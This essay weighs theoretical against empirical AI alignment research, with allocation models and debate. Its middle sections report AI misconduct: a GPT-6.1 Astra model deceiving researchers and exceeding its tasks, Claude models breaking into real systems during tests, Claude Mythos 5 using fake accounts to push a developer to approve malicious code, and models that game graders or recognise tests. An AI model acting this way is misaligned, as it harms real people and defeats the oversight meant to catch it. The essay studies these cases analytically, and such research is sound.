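To decide whether type-2 research draws too many people, one has to ask what the work is worth. In *Classification of AI alignment research*, philip_b ranked it last because of an argument about superintelligence, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Unless humanity goes extinct first, it will one day build a superintelligent AI, and from then on the AI will make the important decisions.
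2. Such an AI would be so powerful that even slight misalignment would be catastrophic.
3. Testing and engineering might align human-level AI, but they cannot align superintelligent AI.
4. The problem will not get easier, so people should start on it now.
5. Too much about it is still confusing for anyone to solve it directly.

philip_b concluded that deconfusion matters most, while admitting to being unsure of the fourth step. The third step does most of the work, because without it type-2 research might help with superintelligence too. In the comments, philip_b estimated that a year of type-2 work does about 15% as much for aligning superintelligence as a year of type-1 work. Experiments can give theorists useful data, and experimenters do some theoretical thinking along the way. That is a good deal more than the post itself suggested.

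### Letting earlier AI do the work

Rohin Shah, the reader who objected that all alignment is "good enough", shared many of philip_b's intuitions but thought the argument skipped a stage. He argued that AI systems will make important decisions long before any is close to omnipotent, and that one of their jobs should be to align their successors. People would then need to align only the first systems that do this job better than humans, and they will have a much clearer idea of what those systems look like than of an omnipotent AI.

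philip_b replied that this barely lowers the standard. A badly misaligned AI that had taken over most research might be too weak to cause a catastrophe itself, but it would build a misaligned successor that wasn't. Shah agreed that people would need a strong guarantee about the earlier system. Another commenter thought Shah's argument was a good one, but said that relying on it meant rolling the dice.

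The odds depend on how reliably each generation passes on its designers' intentions. If there are ten handovers and each succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.99^10, or about 90%. That chance falls to about 60% if each handover succeeds 95% of the time, and to about 35% if each succeeds 90% of the time.

This calculation treats every handover as equally hard. If more capable systems are better at aligning their successors, the early handovers are the dangerous ones, and they would involve systems built with something like today's methods. So if Shah's reply is right, type-2 research is more important than philip_b allowed. The reply also sets a standard the research would have to meet.

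### How exact alignment must be

Shah also doubted that slight misalignment has to be catastrophic. He wrote that every other human is at least a little misaligned with him, yet he would feel comfortable giving some of them godlike power, because he would expect the world to become better by his values than it is today. But people share many values that nobody has to specify. Hardly anyone would want to live under an AI that matched human values in everything except that it cared nothing for consent, even though a list of its values would look almost the same as ours.

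Another commenter thought that power alone creates the need for precision. Nuclear weapons have no goals, but they must still do exactly what their owners intend because they can have such large effects so quickly. If this is right, building AI systems that don't pursue goals would not remove the need for careful alignment.

The commenters then disagreed about whether perfect alignment means anything. One argued that a category can be precisely defined even when its membership is uncertain. For example, a cluster of measurements can be described precisely by its mean of 3.55 and variance of 2.08, though nobody can say for certain whether a point at the edge belongs to it. Human values may be such a pattern. An AI could start with a mistaken picture of what people want and still be perfectly aligned, provided it kept correcting that picture towards the real pattern.

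An opponent replied by comparing human values to the concept of a tree. People disagree about whether a sprouted acorn or a stripped log is a tree, and the same person may answer differently in different contexts, so perhaps the word has no exact meaning. If human values are like this, neither theorists nor experimenters can promise perfect alignment, and both are trying to find out how good is good enough. If there is a real pattern behind human values, however, somebody has to work out what it is and how an AI could find it, which is a type-1 question that jailbreak tests can't answer.

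### Whether only proofs will do

philip_b broadly accepted the view that nothing except proofs will work for a superintelligent agent. A proof does have one advantage that testing can never match, since it covers cases nobody thought to try, and a superintelligence might find many of those. But it applies to a mathematical description of an AI system. The description may leave out something important, such as a hardware fault, or the theorem may guarantee something slightly different from what people wanted. Shah's point that people only ever have more or less confidence in a system applies here too.

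Shah and philip_b discussed embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. philip_b feared that without a theory of it, an AI could not safely modify itself and might not understand that others could damage it, in which case any AI it built would have the same blind spot. Shah replied that evolution produced humans without any understanding of embedded agency, and humans seem to manage.

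philip_b accepted this and withdrew the claim about inherited blind spots. A narrower worry remained. An AI that had learned about its place in the world from ordinary cases might fail in very unusual ones, and becoming nearly omnipotent would be a very unusual one. A third participant wanted the theory for another reason, which the example of evolution doesn't touch. A person is also part of the world they want to change, so a theory of embedded agents might explain what it means for a person to want something.

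### One unit in the best direction

Shah's broadest objection was that the argument is only about importance, while someone who wants to do the most good should also consider how much progress is possible and how many others are already working on the problem. Even a person indifferent to money and reputation might therefore choose type-2 research because it is easier to do. philip_b replied, "Alright, I agree with you about tractability." This concession means that one of the listed incentives, the relative ease of type-2 research, may be a good reason to choose it rather than an excuse.

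One commenter took the opposite view and advised against "searching under the streetlight". The commenter argued that because the world is high-dimensional, one unit of progress in the best direction is worth more than 1,000 units in a random useful direction. If so, researchers should almost ignore how easy a problem is.

The claim can be checked with some geometry. Picture each piece of research as an arrow in a space with n dimensions, and suppose that one particular direction leads straight to aligned superintelligence. An arrow of length 1 has n components, and their squares add up to 1:

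c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ² = 1

If the arrow points in a random direction, no dimension is special, so each squared component averages 1/n. Its component along the best direction is therefore typically about 1/√n.

| Dimensions | Typical component along the best direction | Random units worth one unit in the best direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

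A ratio of 1,000 requires about a million independent dimensions. The space of possible research may have that many, but nobody knows how to count them.

Researchers don't choose their direction at random. Someone who studies jailbreaks usually does so because getting a model to keep to its instructions looks like part of the larger problem. If the work has a component of 0.1 along the best direction, it achieves a tenth as much as equally fast work in that direction, however many dimensions there are. An experimenter who makes progress more than ten times as fast as a theorist would then do more good. philip_b's estimate of 15% implies a loss of just under sevenfold, about what a random direction would give in 44 dimensions.

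However, half of all random directions point away from the goal. The commenter excluded these by specifying a useful direction, but researchers can't always tell whether their direction is useful. People still disagree, for example, about whether RLHF helped on balance. If the component toward the goal is −0.1 instead of 0.1, working ten times as fast does ten times as much harm.

### How many people each kind deserves

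Even a correct ranking wouldn't say how many people should do each kind of research, because the first few people in a neglected area usually achieve more than the next few in a crowded one. A simple assumption is that each doubling of the people in an area adds the same amount of progress, so that going from 10 to 20 helps as much as going from 300 to 600. If w₁ and w₂ are the values of type-1 research and of everything else, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of people, the total value is:

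w₁ ln N₁ + w₂ ln N₂

For a fixed number of people, this is largest when N₁/N₂ = w₁/w₂, so each area should get people in proportion to its value.

By McAleese's headcount, 12 people do foundational research and 592 do everything else. That split is right only if foundational research is worth about a forty-ninth as much as the rest. Someone who thought type-2 research was nine times as valuable as theory would still conclude that it has too many people, because theory's 10% share of the total value would call for about 60 theorists, five times as many as there are now. If philip_b's estimate is read as the relative value of the two areas, 87% of the field, or about 525 people, would work on theory.

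There probably aren't 525 people who could do alignment theory. If Ngo is right that it takes exceptional ability, the value of each extra theorist may fall much faster than the formula assumes, and the best number could be well below 60. The result also depends on who counts as a theorist. If the definition is wide enough to include interpretability, foundational research already has about a quarter of the field, and someone who assigned it 10% of the value would want to shrink it.

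### What type-2 research has achieved

Type-2 researchers can point to clear improvements in the models people use. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, even over long tasks. The company also tests it against jailbreaks that people found in earlier rounds. A new model must pass a set of alignment tests before OpenAI's own staff may use it.

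In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond the tasks they gave it, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

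This is good evidence that type-2 tests can find serious faults and that a company will sometimes act on them at a cost to itself. It reflects less well on type-2 training methods, because OpenAI has one of the world's largest groups of alignment researchers and still trained a model that it didn't trust enough to sell.

Some failures got past the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents and missed some transcripts that contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant,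 and found nothing else as serious. Researchers could hardly have searched that many transcripts without AI, but they were looking for damage that had already happened.

A separate test by UK AISI went wrong in a similar way. The institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

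XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have noticed that they were being tested. A behavioural test can't easily separate these explanations, since a well-aligned model and one that recognises the test would both behave well. Researchers would have to look inside the model or build a test that it couldn't distinguish from ordinary work. This is close to what philip_b feared about relying on experiments, and the problem has appeared in systems far weaker than the ones the argument was about.

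In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are safe. It considers them unlikely to be very good at acting without being noticed, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If they did have such misalignment, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

The evaluation group METR reviewed this case in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's own internal report. They also assessed whether the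 evidence established safety, a harder standard to meet than whether type-2 research had reduced the risk at all.

Limited capabilities may not protect anyone for long. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examined the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

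### What type-1 research has achieved

Theorists have proved some striking results. In 2014, researchers at MIRI and elsewhere studied the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. They showed that two programs can cooperate reliably if each can read the other's code and cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. Logical induction followed in 2016, and Lorell's computer-checked theorem about natural latents came in 2026.

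None of these theorems appears to have changed how a frontier lab trains or tests its models. Supporters can fairly answer that the theorems concern AI systems nobody has built yet. But someone whose theorems were never going to be useful could say the same, so this answer isn't evidence that these theorems will be useful.

Type-1 thinking has had more influence through its concepts. In 2014, Bostrom described an AI that behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong, which no system of the time could have done. Anthropic's *Risk Report* now lists among the main limitations of its case that Anthropic's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Experimenters who look for hidden capabilities or deception are often checking for things that theorists and philosophers described first. But most of these ideas came from informal argument, and researchers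 would probably have thought of some of them anyway once models began to comment on being tested.

The small number of theorists explains part of their thin record. Linear interpolation between the yearly figures in McAleese's table gives about 140 person-years of foundational research between 2015 and 2025, compared with about 2,500 of everything else. If both kinds were equally productive per person-year, type-2 researchers should have about 18 times as much to show. Nobody can measure the two sets of achievements on one scale, but we should expect a shorter list from theorists even if their work was just as good.

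### The comparison with AI capabilities

The history of AI offers another way to judge. In the debate over Wentworth's postmortem, Leo Gao recalled that many researchers in language and computer vision used to insist that neural networks would never be truly intelligent. These critics said the networks were picking up surface patterns and missing whatever meaning or understanding really was, so making them larger was not progress. Neural networks kept improving anyway, and the researchers who attacked intelligence more directly did no better.

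Gao thought at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had nothing to do with progress towards AGI. The field still advanced alarmingly fast. Researchers at the time also didn't recognise the work that turned out to matter. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and hardly anyone noticed the 2020 paper that showed how predictably language models improve with more data and computing power. If alignment is similar, its solution may come from work that looks shallow today.

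Wentworth proposed testing whether the results of such work are general enough to remain useful once people have solved the rest of the problem and much else has changed. Gao replied that this was like asking, when GPT-2 appeared, whether language models would scale, a good question that nobody could have answered then. GPT-2's stories about unicorns might have been a step towards AGI or a passing amusement.

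The comparison with capabilities research encourages experimenters, because they made more progress than the people who waited for a proper theory of intelligence. But capabilities researchers could see whether they were succeeding. When a model failed, they trained another one, and a higher score on a hard test usually meant a better model. With a superintelligence, people may not get a second attempt, and a high score on an alignment test may mean only that the model has learned to recognise the test. Trial and error could make systems much more capable without producing one that never fails badly.

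Gao's example also works only in hindsight. For every neglected idea that became GPT-3, there were many shallow-looking ideas that were simply shallow.

### Work that crosses the line

Some of the most promising recent research combines theory with experiments. One example is work on reward-seeking, in which a model tries to please whatever is grading it instead of doing what its users want. Theorists had reasons to expect this before anyone measured it. In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues proved that a measure of success is safe to maximise without limit only if it ranks every possible way of behaving exactly as the designers would. If a system can raise any other measure at all, it can do so in some way that makes the designers worse off.

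*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether training produces the habit. The researchers hypothesized that reinforcement learning is the main cause, because working out what the grader rewards is a reliable way to score well on almost any task. They took four versions of OpenAI's o3, from early to late in a single training run with no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. The later versions followed the grader more, which fit the hypothesis.

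In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published a mathematical framework for such changes in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. The framework predicts that, for the same total computing power, training on a wider variety of tasks will favour strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

To see why this might happen, suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts. If they are all on one task, a trick that works only on that task has 10,000 chances to earn a reward and grow stronger. If the developer spreads them evenly over 100 tasks, each such trick has only 100 chances, but the habit of guessing what the grader will reward can still earn rewards on all 10,000 attempts.

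This framework is theoretical in method, but it is about the training of neural networks, it was written by people at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and experimenters can check its predictions on the next training run. It also concerns a general reason why training goes wrong, which may still apply to much more capable systems. philip_b's ranking has no obvious place for it. If theory needs to be like this to be useful, the shortage of people who can do both kinds of work matters more, and the shortage in pure agent foundations less. People who can do both would count as Connectors in the MATS interviews, and few employers wanted them.

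### What an incentive can prove

A view can be true even if somebody has a selfish reason to hold it. An engineer paid $400,000 to test language models may be right that testing them is the best way to reduce the danger. Philip_b's four incentives therefore can't establish that type-2 research is overrated, but they do count against the argument that so many thoughtful people can't all be wrong.

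A small model shows how far they answer it. Let b be the share of researchers who follow the incentives into type-2 research whatever its merits. Suppose everyone else tries to choose the more valuable kind and gets it right 70% of the time. The share who choose type-2 is then:

if type-2 is better: b + 0.7(1 − b)

if type-1 is better: b + 0.3(1 − b)

The last column of the table divides the first of these by the second. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence from one person's choice of type-2, where 1 means no evidence.

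| Share who follow incentives | Choose type-2 if it is better | Choose type-2 if type-1 is better | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 30% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 85% | 65% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 97% | 93% | 1.04 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

When incentives strongly favor type-2 research, its popularity among researchers is almost no evidence that it deserves them. But its popularity is never evidence against it, because researchers are at least as likely to choose type-2 research if it deserves them as if it doesn't.

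McAleese's headcount, in which about 98% of researchers do something other than foundational work, doesn't show which type of research is better. The model predicts that figure if type-2 is better and 93% of people follow incentives, but also if type-1 is better and 97% do. Nobody can measure b well enough to tell these cases apart. Researchers also copy one another, so their choices are not all independent judgments.

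In the same model, a person's choice of theory is evidence of strength 2.3 in its favour however large b is, because the model includes no incentive to choose theory. Real theorists do have incentives, which weakens this argument for type-1 research. Many of them enjoy mathematics, and some would accept lower pay to do it, as Stern's biologists did for scientific freedom. A theorist can also work for years without running an experiment that might show that the whole approach is mistaken. A proof can fail, as the first one about natural latents did, but that doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving.

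One commenter on philip_b's post described a bias that affects everyone in the field. Understanding any approach well takes so long that people become reluctant to admit they chose poorly, and they judge other approaches by the standards of their own. For example, a theorist might find a jailbreak experiment shallow, while an experimenter might find a theorem about ideal agents untestable. Each may be right, but each would probably make the other's criticism if they had spent those years on the other's approach.

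The views of people who act against their own interests are more informative. MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations after working on it for a decade, so their pessimism about it deserves more weight than the same opinion from a lab employee. Paul Christiano moved the other way, leaving his role leading alignment research at OpenAI to found ARC, where he turned to theory. Neither case supports a simple verdict, since MIRI's leaders also had a low opinion of type-2 research, and Christiano continued to defend his earlier work on RLHF.

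### Telling bias from judgement

Better evidence would come from what people choose when pay and posts are equal. The summer 2026 round of MATS came fairly close to those conditions, because the fellowship offered everyone the same length and broadly the same support. It drew 687 applicants for its Theory track and 1,683 for its Empirical track, or 41 Theory applicants for every 100 Empirical ones. In McAleese's headcount of jobs, there are 2 foundational researchers for every 100 others.

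The comparison overstates interest in theory, because applicants could easily choose both tracks and the Theory track includes work that isn't type-1. But applicants also knew that more jobs would be waiting for experimenters afterwards, which would have discouraged some from choosing theory. A gap this wide still suggests that a lack of posts keeps out many people who would be willing to try theoretical work. It doesn't show whether they would be good at it or had thought carefully about its value.

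Other observations would help to separate motives from opinions:

- A funder could offer new researchers two years of guaranteed work in either field, at the same salary and with equally good supervision. If nearly all of them still chose experiments, pay and job security could not be the explanation.
- A survey could ask experimenters where the next ten researchers should go, leaving out the question of what they want to do themselves. If most of them said theory, their own careers would be poor evidence of what they believe.
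- Researchers could record their opinion of each field every year. When somebody's opinion of theory falls before they leave it, judgement may have caused the move. When it falls only after they have taken a job at a lab, the job may have caused the opinion.

Researchers of both kinds could also write down in advance what would change their minds. An experimenter might predict that a method developed on one model will still work on the next three generations, and agree to look for other work if it doesn't. Wentworth and Lorell could say how many networks they would search without finding natural latents before concluding that the theory doesn't describe networks. Someone who chose a field for its salary or its elegance would find it uncomfortable to make such a promise and even harder to keep it.
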